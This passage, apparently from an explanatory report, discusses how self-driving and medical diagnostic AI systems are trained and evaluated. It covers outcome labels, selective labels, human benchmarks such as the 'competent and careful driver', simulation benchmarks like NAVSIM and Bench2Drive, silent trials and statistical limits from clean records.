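On navhard, ZTRS scored 45.5, compared with 41.7 for a similar planner trained partly on human demonstrations. On ordinary scenes, ZTRS scored 85.3, compared with 86.2 when Li and colleagues trained the same system to imitate people instead. The navhard scores aren't comparable with NegWAM's because the benchmark's scoring changed between the two papers. The same rule-based planner scored 51.3 in one and 56.6 in the other.

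In these tests, the planner did not need a human answer for each scene, and it did better than its imitation-trained counterpart in difficult scenes. It still relied on human data, because its candidate paths were clusters of paths from nuPlan, a collection of recorded human driving. It could therefore choose only manoeuvres that resembled those people had made. People also wrote the rules and set their weights. With a reward for safety alone, the planner made much less progress and scored 72.0 overall. Adding progress to the reward raised the score to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3.

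Li and colleagues mention two earlier systems, GigaFlow and CaRL, that learned to drive from scratch in simulation. Both received the positions of other road users directly, so they did not have to interpret camera images. Lu and colleagues trained a controller without imitation or a reward for progress. It covered only 71% of the distance the human drove and tended to swerve and accelerate abruptly. Human demonstrations can make up for gaps in a reward that a developer would otherwise have to fill by hand.

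### Outcome labels in diagnosis

Nobody can write a rule that checks a scan for a missed cancer, so medicine relies on finding out what happened to the patient. A biopsy is the most direct way to find out. It still depends on a pathologist's judgement, and the needle can miss the tumour, but the pathologist has no particular reason to misread the same cases as the radiologist.

Other mistakes come to light when a patient develops symptoms after a normal screening result. A cancer that appears before the next scheduled screen is called an interval cancer. It doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the tumour may have been visible on the earlier scan or may not have existed yet. If a developer labels the earlier scans of all these patients as cancer, some of the labelled scans will show no tumour. Those labels are noise for a system that detects tumours, though they may be useful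 for one that estimates future risk. Asking radiologists to review the scans helps to separate the cases, but knowing the diagnosis makes a faint shadow seem more obvious than it was.

Whether a patient later develops disease is a problematic training label when treatment works. Suppose the retinal network learns to predict whether patients will lose their sight within two years. Patients with severe swelling may keep their sight because a specialist treated them promptly. If the training data don't record the treatment, the network could learn that severe swelling is fairly safe.

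A study of knee pain shows how much the choice of label can change what a network learns. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, using signs such as a narrowed joint space. In the United States, Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' own pain scores, rather than radiologists' grades, from X-rays.

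The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs related to pain that the grading scale leaves out. A network trained on the grades would probably not have learned these signs.

A pain score comes from the person in pain, but it is still a report and not strictly an outcome. It can also depend on things an X-ray doesn't show, such as poor sleep or a bad back. Because Pierson and colleagues used existing records, their results don't show whether patients would do better if surgeons relied on the network's score.

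### Patients whom nobody tested

Biopsy results exist only for patients whom a clinician decided to biopsy. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier human decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. A system trained on these cases can reproduce clinicians' mistakes even if every recorded label is correct.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 suspicious skin spots, and 10% of the dark spots and 10% of the pale ones are cancerous. Its doctors tend to overlook cancer in the pale ones.

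| | Dark spots | Pale spots |
|---|---|---|
| All spots | 800 | 200 |
| Actual cancers | 80 | 20 |
| Spots biopsied | 200 | 10 |
| Cancers found | 72 | 2 |

If a developer treats every spot without a biopsy as healthy, the cancer rate appears to be 9% for dark spots (72 of 800) and 1% for pale ones (2 of 200). The network then learns that pale spots are one-ninth as likely to be cancerous, which repeats the doctors' mistake. Using only the biopsied spots gives rates of 36% and 20%, which still makes pale spots look safer. Both rates are also far too high for spots in general, because the doctors chose to biopsy the ones that worried them.

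The problem also distorts testing. A network that flagged exactly the 210 spots the doctors biopsied would catch all 74 recorded cancers, for an apparent sensitivity of 100%. Its true sensitivity would be 74%, since there were 100 cancers. If a better network also flagged the 18 pale cancers that the doctors missed, testers relying on the records would count all 18 as false alarms.

The clinic could find out by testing some of the spots its doctors would normally leave alone. If it biopsied 50 of the remaining 190 pale spots at random, it would expect to find about five cancers, enough to show something was wrong. Patients and doctors may reasonably object to cutting out spots that look harmless. Photographing the spots again after a few months is easier on patients, and linking clinic records to a cancer registry requires nothing from them. But the missed cancers may take years to appear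 in the registry, which will not include patients who move away.

When a driver overrides the car, nobody sees what the car would have done next. A developer can simulate the next few seconds without the override, using assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. In diagnosis, a simulation can't show whether an untested spot was cancerous, so a clinic has to examine the patient again or wait.

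## Which human the system must match

Developers and regulators usually judge a driving or diagnostic system by comparing it with a person who does the same job, and the result depends heavily on which person they choose. "As safe as a human driver" can mean as safe as the average across all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, as safe as a sober, attentive driver, or as safe as one who is also cautious. In diagnosis, they may choose a general clinician, a specialist or a panel of specialists.

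Suppose sober, attentive drivers have one crash per million kilometres. People who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone do 5% of the driving and crash ten times as often. The average for all driving is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million kilometres. A system with 1.2 crashes per million kilometres would crash 17% less often than the average driver but 20% more often than a sober, attentive one.

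The same problem arises in diagnosis. The retinal specialists in Krause and colleagues' study individually caught 74–82% of disease, while their majority vote caught 88%. A network that caught 85% would therefore do better than every specialist but worse than their majority vote.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, lists three safety standards that the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had put to the public. A self-driving car could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed.

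### The "competent and careful" driver

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The text of the regulation describes this driver as careful as well as competent. Member countries have six months from 30 July to object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

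UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) uses nearly the same words but sets two tests. The government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. This part of the Act was not yet in force in June 2026. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

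A vehicle could pass either test and fail the other. If robotaxis drive carefully but draw passengers away from trains and buses, there will be more cars on the road and possibly more crashes. A system that drives slightly worse than a careful person could still make the roads safer if it mostly carries people who would otherwise have driven drunk. The Department for Transport argues that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, road safety will improve overall, because average drivers include the impaired and distracted. That follows only if automated trips mainly replace trips that average drivers would have made.

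The phrase also needs a testable definition. The department's draft principles describe behaviour such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition for lane-keeping systems: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

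Under the UN rules, the manufacturer makes much of the choice. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, according to draft guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver or check it against a list of behaviours, and the guidance doesn't favour either approach. Two manufacturers could therefore compare their systems with rather different people and both claim to match a competent and careful driver.

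### Turning the standard into a stopping distance

An older rule, UN Regulation 157, describes a reference driver in numbers. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, divides dangerous situations into those that a competent and careful driver could have prevented and those that such a driver could not. The system must avoid a collision in the preventable ones. Two computer models of a driver provide guidance on which situations are preventable.

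The simpler model reacts to another car cutting in as follows:

1. The other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane, and the driver starts to notice.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop.

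The model treats a cut-in as dangerous only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds. If the other car keeps a steady speed, the gap the driver needs is

$$d = v\,t_r+\Big(v\,t_b-\tfrac{1}{6}a\,t_b^2\Big)+\frac{\big(v-\tfrac12 a\,t_b\big)^2}{2a},$$

where *v* is the difference in speed, *t_r* is the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, *t_b* is the 0.6 seconds of build-up and *a* is the full braking force per unit of mass, 7.6 m/s². The terms give the distance lost before braking, during the build-up and during full braking.

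For example, suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when another moves in ahead of it at 20 km/h. The gap closes at 11.1 metres per second, shrinking by 12.8 metres before braking starts, 6.2 metres as the braking builds up and 5.1 metres during full braking. The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 24 metres to avoid a crash. If the gap was 27 metres, a crash would count as preventable, and a system that crashed would fail. If the model driver took half a second longer to react, the limit would rise to about 30 metres and the same crash would be excusable.

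The regulation's other model anticipates risks and brakes in proportion to them. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, another car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each near-crash with the model's braking in place of the volunteer's. The simpler model generally braked later than the volunteers had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The model that anticipates risks generally braked much earlier than the volunteers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

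The comparison favours the volunteers, because the sample included only near-crashes and so left out people who failed to brake in time. Earlier researchers had also excluded events in which distraction contributed. But the three crashes are still a problem for the regulation, because its simpler model would classify them as unpreventable even though ordinary motorists had prevented them.

Waymo uses a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", who is sober and never looks away from the developing danger. The model estimates when such a driver would realize that another road user was behaving unexpectedly, rather than starting a clock when another car crosses a fixed line. It then simulates an evasive manoeuvre, which Waymo can compare with what its software does in the same situation.

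Nobody is always attentive, so NIEON is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. But it mainly measures how well someone responds once a conflict has begun. A careful driver avoids many conflicts, for example by slowing down beside a line of parked cars before a child runs out. A system could react faster than NIEON and still drive past those cars too fast. Regulation 157's simpler model has the same limitation, since it does not respond until the other car has started to move over.

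### Scoring a system against human answers

A crash happens whether or not an expert recognizes it, but many tests of diagnostic systems have no such independent result. They score the system against a reference standard, the answers that the testers treat as correct. Clinicians usually supply these answers, so the standard contains their mistakes.

Suppose that each case has two possible answers and that the reference is right in 90% of cases. A perfect system disagrees with it in the other 10% and scores 90%. A system that copies the reference, mistakes included, scores 100%. Other systems fall in between:

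| System | Actually right | Score against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference exactly | 90% | 100% |
| Copies the reference's errors and adds others in 5% of cases | 85% | 95% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 90% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the reference's | 95% | 86% |

The two systems with the highest scores are also wrong most often. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe the conundrum of using human answers to train and test systems that are supposed to surpass humans. This circularity makes it hard to show that a system is better than the people who wrote the answers.

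For some diagnoses, it's debatable whether a more correct answer exists. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly from the percentage of plasma cells in bone marrow. Experts disagree about which borderline cells to label as plasma cells. Gitau argues that a system with 94% accuracy on such labels agrees with a professional standard 94% of the time, which is different from being right about the patient that often. Later outcomes can still show that one way of counting cells is more useful than another, because some patients get worse without treatment and others don't.

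### When a coin toss looks like an expert

Circularity also affects the human side of the comparison. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers reference answers set by the majority vote of several experts. If 60% of experts choose the majority answer in a typical case, another expert with similar training should score about 60%, while tossing a coin between two answers would score about 50%. On 100 such cases, the expert has almost no chance of scoring 80%.

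The researchers checked this on 500 chest X-rays, using five radiologists' votes as the reference and three other radiologists as the experts. The three experts matched the reference about 95% of the time when the five all agreed, but 63% of the time when the five split three to two.

Mixing clear and disputed cases can make a weak system look like an expert. In one task, Elangovan and colleagues compared radiologists with two leading general-purpose AI models at spotting medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, on X-rays. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that were correct. On X-rays where the reference radiologists agreed, the other radiologists scored 0.98, and both AI models scored more than 0.22 lower. On the most disputed X-rays, the radiologists fell to 0.72, slightly below the AI models' average of 0.76. A developer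 who reported only an overall score could miss most of the gap on the clear cases.

Reporting results separately by level of agreement among panel members makes a comparison much more informative, but it can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares.

The comparison also depends on whether the human sits on the panel. Suppose three readers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Each will agree with the panel's majority 84% of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it. An equally accurate fourth reader will agree only 74% of the time. If that fourth reader is a diagnostic system, it will appear ten percentage points worse than the panel members, even though it is just as accurate.

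### The same students, scored against two references

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how changing the reference can change a study's conclusion. The researchers asked 51 Hungarian high-school students, none with medical training, to decide whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this twice, four weeks apart, once alone and once with suggestions from a network. The X-rays came from a public collection, and the network had learned from other X-rays with that collection's labels. The researchers chose the 50 images so that the network's answers would match those labels on 70% of them.

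The suggestions raised the students' accuracy, measured against the collection's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant improvement. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the same images independently. This panel judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that was not significant in the main analysis.

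Most of that change came from dropping the doubtful images rather than from correcting labels. On the same 27 images, the benefit was not significant under the collection's own labels either. The students had improved most on the 23 doubtful images, where the network steered them towards the collection's answers. But when the researchers kept all 50 images, the benefit practically disappeared if they counted the doubtful ones as healthy, and was small and not significant if they counted them as diseased.

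The study doesn't establish that the panel was closer to the truth, and its members agreed poorly on exact grades before they discussed them. The students did slightly better just after seeing the network's suggestions than just before, even on the 27 clear images, so the study doesn't show that the network was useless either. With so few images and untrained teenagers as readers, the percentages are weak evidence of how much radiologists would gain. But they show that a developer could report either a clear benefit or almost none from the same answers.

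### Is being safer than people enough?

Choosing a human benchmark still leaves the question of whether beating it justifies release. The usual argument has three premises:

1. People doing the job now cause a known amount of harm.
2. The system would cause less.
3. If releasing the system reduces total harm, releasing it is justified.

The harm that human error causes is better measured in driving than in diagnosis. Police and hospitals count road deaths, but nobody has a full count of the cancers that doctors miss, because of the selective labels problem. Even in driving, a count of human errors can mislead. According to a figure cited by the Department for Transport, human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Britain in 2020. An automated car wouldn't necessarily prevent all of those, and it would have some collisions that a person would have avoided.

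Showing that a system causes less harm takes evidence about that particular system, and a later section covers how much. The premise about total harm is more philosophical. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made a well-known case for it in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modelled, more people died when the cars were held back until they were safer.

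To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a fifth of a country's driving causes 200 deaths a year, and automated cars could take over that fifth. Cars that are 10% safer would save 20 lives a year. If the country instead waits ten years for cars that are 75% safer, it will then save 150 lives a year, but 200 people will have died whom the early cars would have saved. Releasing the early cars is clearly better if it doesn't delay the later ones.

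That condition is decisive, because if a few shocking crashes turn the public against automated cars and delay the better ones by two years, early release saves 240 lives over twelve years, while waiting saves 300. Early release could instead bring the better cars sooner, if experience on the road helps developers improve them. Public opinion may favour some delay. The department cites a survey by DG Cities, a British consultancy, which found that making the cars safer than careful and competent drivers could greatly increase public support.

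The department argues against such a higher standard on the grounds that waiting for it would lead to more deaths. But the same reasoning could justify a lower standard, because it's not obvious why a country should wait for cars that match careful drivers when cars slightly better than the average driver are ready. The best reason is probably that people want each car to drive acceptably and also want fewer deaths overall.

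### Who bears the harm that remains

Total harm can fall even as some of it shifts from one group to another. If road deaths fell from 100 to 80 a year but pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30, passengers would get most of the benefit, while the added deaths would be among people who may never ride in an automated car. Similarly, a diagnostic network could find more skin cancers overall but miss more of them in patients with dark skin.

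Requiring evidence that no major group is worse off is a better defence of release than pointing to a lower total. A lower total reduces overall risk for most people, because they are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, but this argument is weaker for someone who can't afford the service and hardly applies when risk differs by skin colour. The department repeats Waymo's claim that its cars have 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers have, which would mean that both groups benefit. The requirement can't cover every group, since some will have more crashes by chance and others are too small to measure.

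### Mistakes that people would not make

Automated systems also make new kinds of error. A car might brake hard for a shadow, or a network might miss a large tumour because of a mark on the film. A strange mistake is no worse than a familiar one for the person harmed, so both count equally in the argument from total harm.

The difference matters in practice, though. Other people protect themselves by predicting errors. Pedestrians know roughly when a driver is likely to stop, and a senior radiologist knows what a tired junior tends to overlook. Neither knows what to expect from an unfamiliar system. Test designers have the same difficulty, because they often choose scenarios from human crashes. Regulation 157's driver models cover cars that cut in, cars that leave the lane to reveal an obstacle and cars that brake suddenly. Tests in those scenarios would not reveal a tendency to brake for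 shadows. New errors are therefore a reason to doubt that the system causes less harm, even for someone who cares only about the total.

### One fault in every car or hospital

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but cars with the same software can all make the same one on the same day. Suppose 10,000 human drivers have about 100 serious crashes a year. A fleet of 10,000 automated cars has 50, plus a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that causes another 2,000. The fleet is safer on average, with 70 a year in the long run. But there is a 95% chance that five years will pass without a faulty update, and over that time its record will show 50 serious crashes a year.

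Shared software also makes repairs faster. Tesla's rolling-stop recall needed only a software update, while retraining tens of thousands of drivers would take much longer. A developer can send each update to 1% of the fleet first. If the fault shows up before the other cars receive the update, the expected number of crashes falls from 2,000 to about 20.

These safeguards depend on noticing the fault quickly, which is much easier with crashes than with missed diagnoses. If an update makes the retinal network overlook one form of disease, every clinic that uses it may send those patients home for another year. The first sign could be patients who come back with damaged sight. Clinics would find out sooner if specialists kept reading a random sample of the photographs the network had cleared, although this would use some of the time the network saves.

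## Testing on recorded cases and in simulation

An open-loop test runs a system on recorded cases, and the system's output does not change what comes next. For example, a developer gives the steering network a stored camera frame, compares its output with the driver's steering, and moves on to the next stored frame regardless of the result. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the system's actions determine the situations it meets next.

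Open-loop tests are cheap, safe and easy to repeat. They suit the retinal network fairly well, but in driving they don't show how errors compound, and even the errors they do measure can be misleading.

### Why agreement with a recorded driver is weak evidence

Suppose a recording contains 10,000 frames. Network A always steers one degree away from the driver's angle, alternating between left and right, which a passenger would hardly notice. Network B matches the driver perfectly except for ten frames at a junction, where it steers 20 degrees the wrong way, which would crash the car. Yet B's average error is only 0.02 degrees, compared with 1 degree for A. B still scores better if the errors are squared to give large ones more weight, with an average of 0.4 compared with 1 for A.

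In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well a steering network's error on recorded driving predicts its performance in simulation. They trained 45 networks, saved versions at several stages of training, and had them attempt trips in the CARLA simulator. Among the half with the lowest squared steering error on recorded driving, the correlation between that error and the share of trips completed had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

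The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test recordings included views from cameras angled left and right. These views resemble what a car sees after it has drifted, so they test recovery as well as imitation.

A network can also get a good open-loop score without sensing the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a simple network the car's speed and recent path, but no camera or laser data, so it could not detect pedestrians. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, it did about as well as networks that used camera or laser data, and reduced the average distance from the human's path by about 20%. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that when networks with cameras also receive the car's speed, acceleration and rotation, those measurements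 largely determine their plans.

Some researchers still defend open-loop tests. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that the problem lies in the choice of test data and scoring. Codevilla and colleagues' side-camera result supports that view, and NAVSIM's record partly supports it.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM simulates a car following the system's four-second plan through a recorded scene, and scores the consequences instead of the distance from the human's path. In the first version, the score is

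$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12},$$

where NC falls below 1 if the car causes a collision, DAC is 0 if it leaves the road, TTC covers near-collisions, C is comfort and EP is progress. Benchmarks usually multiply the result by 100. A safe, comfortable plan with a progress score of 0.8 gets 92, and the same plan gets 0 if it leaves the road.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared open-loop results with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Distance from the human's path had no significant relationship with closed-loop driving across seven systems. NAVSIM scores ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive, with a rank correlation of 0.90. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but dropped from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and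 colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalizes. Eight published results are a small sample, and the systems differed in much more than their plans.

The first version of NAVSIM is an open-loop test because the system plans only once. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that also tests recovery. Before the test, software renders images from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The system plans again from each position, and the positions nearest the end of its first plan count most. Across 83 planners, this two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with closed-loop results in another simulator, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage score.

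The second version also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same violation in that scene. This avoids penalizing a system for crossing a line to get around an obstacle, but it also excuses running a red light if the recorded driver ran it too. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may overlook important failures.

By 2026, the original NAVSIM test had become too easy to separate the leading systems. In a table of published results in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), 18 of 21 scores fall between 89 and 92. The two-stage test on the difficult navhard scenes leaves more room for improvement. Its highest score in March 2026 was 56.6, from a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of other road users. The best learned system, DrivoR, scored 54.5.

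### Closed-loop benchmarks in 2026

Bench2Drive consists of 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around one difficult situation. A route's driving score is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores 50, the same as one that stops halfway without an infraction.

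In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) reran eight systems on the benchmark. The best one that drives from sensor data, TFv6, had a driving score of 94 and succeeded on 86% of routes. They also found that the benchmark's default controller sometimes overrides a system's steering and aims the car at a point on the route. On a ten-route subset, turning this off cut the score of one well-known system, UniAD, from 53 to 20, while another, VAD, stayed at 52. A program that drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route without using the cameras scored 49.

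The benchmark's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still (a correlation of 0.97), so systems that got stuck appeared to give the smoothest rides.

AlpaSim, a simulator from NVIDIA, rebuilds recorded drives so that the cameras show what the car would see wherever it goes. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their system, an adapted version of openpilot, with five others. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from its route. Otherwise the score depends on the car's progress, up to a maximum of 1.

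| System | Trained in AlpaSim | NAVSIM score, first version | AlpaSim score | Scenes scoring zero, out of 433 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | No | 93.7 | 0.35 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 91.7 | 0.33 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | No | 89.5 | 0.19 | 299 |
| py123d_garage | Yes | 88.6 | 0.77 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 88.5 | 0.91 | 35 |
| openpilot, unadapted | No | 82.0 | 0.38 | 247 |

The system with the best NAVSIM score failed in half the scenes. The comparison puts it at a disadvantage because rebuilt images look different from real ones, and only two of the systems had trained on them. The researchers also used these 433 scenes to choose between versions of Lao Siji, which probably inflated its score, although Lao Siji also came third in a separate competition with hidden test scenes.

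### Checking the simulator

A simulated car can pass a test because it drives well or because the simulator makes driving too easy. Developers can check the vehicle model by comparing simulated stopping distances with measurements from a test track. They can check the simulated images by running the same network on real photographs and on rendered copies, then comparing the results.

Cao and colleagues tested a driving network trained only on real images. Its planning score was 62.3 on real photographs and 61.0 on rendered versions of the same views, so the rendering made little difference. On views rendered from shifted positions, the score fell to 44.2. The network identified roads and vehicles about as well in the shifted views as in the rendered original ones, which suggests that most of the fall came from the unfamiliar positions rather than poor images. But no real photographs exist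 from the shifted positions, so the rendered views there can't be compared directly with real ones.

The correlation of 0.89 for NAVSIM's second version compares one simulation with another, so it doesn't show that the scores predict how real vehicles perform, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that it does. A stronger test would be to repeat real drives in simulation with the same software and check whether it fails in the same places. Those drives would have to include emergencies, because a simulator can reproduce ordinary lane-keeping accurately and still get a skid wrong.

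### Simulated road users

Popular simulators usually control other vehicles with simple rules or replay their recorded movements (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). Replayed cars can't react to the test car. In one of Gao, Liu and colleagues' experiments, the test car stopped where the human driver had stopped and waited as long, but if it then set off slightly late, the replayed car behind drove into it. Conversely, if rule-based cars always brake in time when another car cuts in, a controller that cuts in aggressively will look safe.

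Simulated drivers trained by imitation can react more like people, but their errors can compound once the test car does something unusual. They may also break traffic rules too rarely. If real drivers run a red light once in every thousand junctions, but a simulated driver always picks the most common action, the test car will face no red-light violations in a million simulated junctions, when it should face about a thousand.

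Simulation can also miss a controller's faults if the controller and the simulated drivers learned from the same recordings. If everyone in those recordings followed too closely, the controller would leave short gaps and the simulated drivers would behave as if such gaps were normal. Traffic would flow smoothly, and the test would not reveal the fault. Developers can reduce this risk by training the simulated drivers on separate data and checking that near-misses and hard braking occur as often in simulation as on real roads.

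### Choosing rare scenarios

Most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving, so testers pick difficult scenes. They can write the scenes by hand, as in Bench2Drive, or search recordings for unprotected turns and dense traffic, as in navhard. They can also vary the speeds and gaps in a scene until the system fails. Each of these methods makes failures easier to find, but the resulting failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving.

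To estimate real risk, testers have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs. Suppose abrupt cut-ins happen 100 times per million kilometres and the car crashes in 2% of them, while pedestrians step out suddenly 10 times per million kilometres and the car crashes in 10% of those cases. Over a million kilometres, cut-ins would lead to two crashes and pedestrians stepping out to one. In a test with equal numbers of each, the car would crash 6% of the time, and cut-ins would wrongly appear to be the smaller source of crashes. The frequencies of very rare scenarios are rough estimates, and the weighting omits any scenario that nobody thought of.

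### From stored scans to clinicians

Diagnostic developers usually begin with a retrospective test, which scores the system on stored cases with known answers. This shows how well the system matches the reference standard on similar cases, but developers often include extra patients with disease so that a small test set contains enough of them. Suppose a network has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If half the patients in the test set have the disease, 90% of those it flags will have it. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, only about 8% of those it flags will have it, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

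Testing on data from other hospitals can reveal shortcuts that work only where the system was trained. Zech and colleagues' network for detecting pneumonia, for example, did much worse on images from Indiana than on new images from its training hospitals. Good results at three outside hospitals don't guarantee a good result at a fourth, which may have different scanners or patients.

Testing a diagnostic system alone, on recorded cases or in simulation, doesn't show what clinicians will do with its output. In a reader study, several clinicians read the same cases with and without the system, often weeks apart so that they forget their earlier answers. Suppose clinicians find 80 of 100 cancers and a network finds 85. If the network finds the same 80 plus five more, it can add at most five. If it finds 65 of those 80 and all 20 that the clinicians missed, together they could find all 100, but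 only if the clinicians know when to trust the network. The network finds 85 cancers either way, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how much it could help.

Reader studies are artificial because the clinicians know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers, and they may work without the patient's notes or the usual interruptions. A study with only 50 scans also provides little evidence about rare diseases, even if it has many readers.

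### Silent trials and shadow mode

In a silent trial, the system runs on data from current hospital patients, and researchers record its outputs without showing them to the clinicians. This can reveal faults that don't appear in tidy stored data, such as scans in the wrong format or laboratory results that arrive two hours after the blood sample. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive. Because the clinicians never see the outputs, the system can't influence their diagnoses, which researchers may later use as labels.

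Timing is especially important for systems that give warnings. Kamran and colleagues found from stored records that the Epic sepsis model did no better than chance before clinicians suspected sepsis. A silent trial that compared the time of each alert with the time of the clinicians' first orders could have revealed this before anyone relied on the model.

A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would respond sensibly or whether patients would benefit. Those questions require a prospective trial. A silent trial also doesn't solve the selective labels problem, because patients who aren't tested still have no recorded answer. And if the system flags a probable cancer that the radiologist missed, researchers checking the outputs may feel ethically obliged to tell someone, and the trial would then no longer be silent for that patient.

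The driving equivalent is shadow mode, in which a person drives while the car's software proposes actions that the car doesn't carry out. Both methods use live data and put nobody at risk from the system's decisions. Shadow mode is good at finding unusual events, because the car can save the recording whenever the software's proposed action differs sharply from the driver's. If the software proposed braking hard and the driver continued without incident, the proposal was probably a false alarm. The software's predictions about other road users are also easy to check, provided the proposed action wouldn't have changed what they did.

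But shadow mode is an open-loop test, even though it takes place on a real road. Suppose the software's steering would move the car five centimetres too far left every half second. In shadow mode, the human driver keeps the car in the centre of the lane, so each proposal looks only five centimetres wrong. If the software were driving and didn't correct itself, the car would be two metres off course after 20 seconds.

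A silent trial of a system that interviews patients can't show how they would respond to the system's own questions, because the clinician's questions determine what the patient says next. A silent trial of the retinal network doesn't have this weakness.

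## How many miles or patients are enough

A system can pass every test on recorded or simulated data and still have a fault that appears only on real roads or with real patients. Actual use can reveal such faults, but the worst harms are rare, so a clean record may only mean that the system has not been observed for long enough.

### What a clean record shows

Call each mile driven, or each diseased patient examined, a trial, and let *p* be the chance of a serious failure in one trial. If failures are independent, the chance of having none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

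$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If the retinal network catches the disease in all 100 diseased patients in a study, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3%. A national programme that photographs 10,000 people with the disease each year could therefore miss as many as 300 of them. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 diseased patients with no misses. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, that means examining about 3,000 people.

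The limit is much looser for rare forms of the disease. If only ten of the 100 patients had the form that most threatens sight, a perfect record on those ten leaves an upper limit of 26%. (With so few patients the shortcut is inaccurate, and gives 30%.)

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the cases the system will handle later. For example, we can't use a million crash-free miles on dry streets to put an upper limit on the crash rate in snow.

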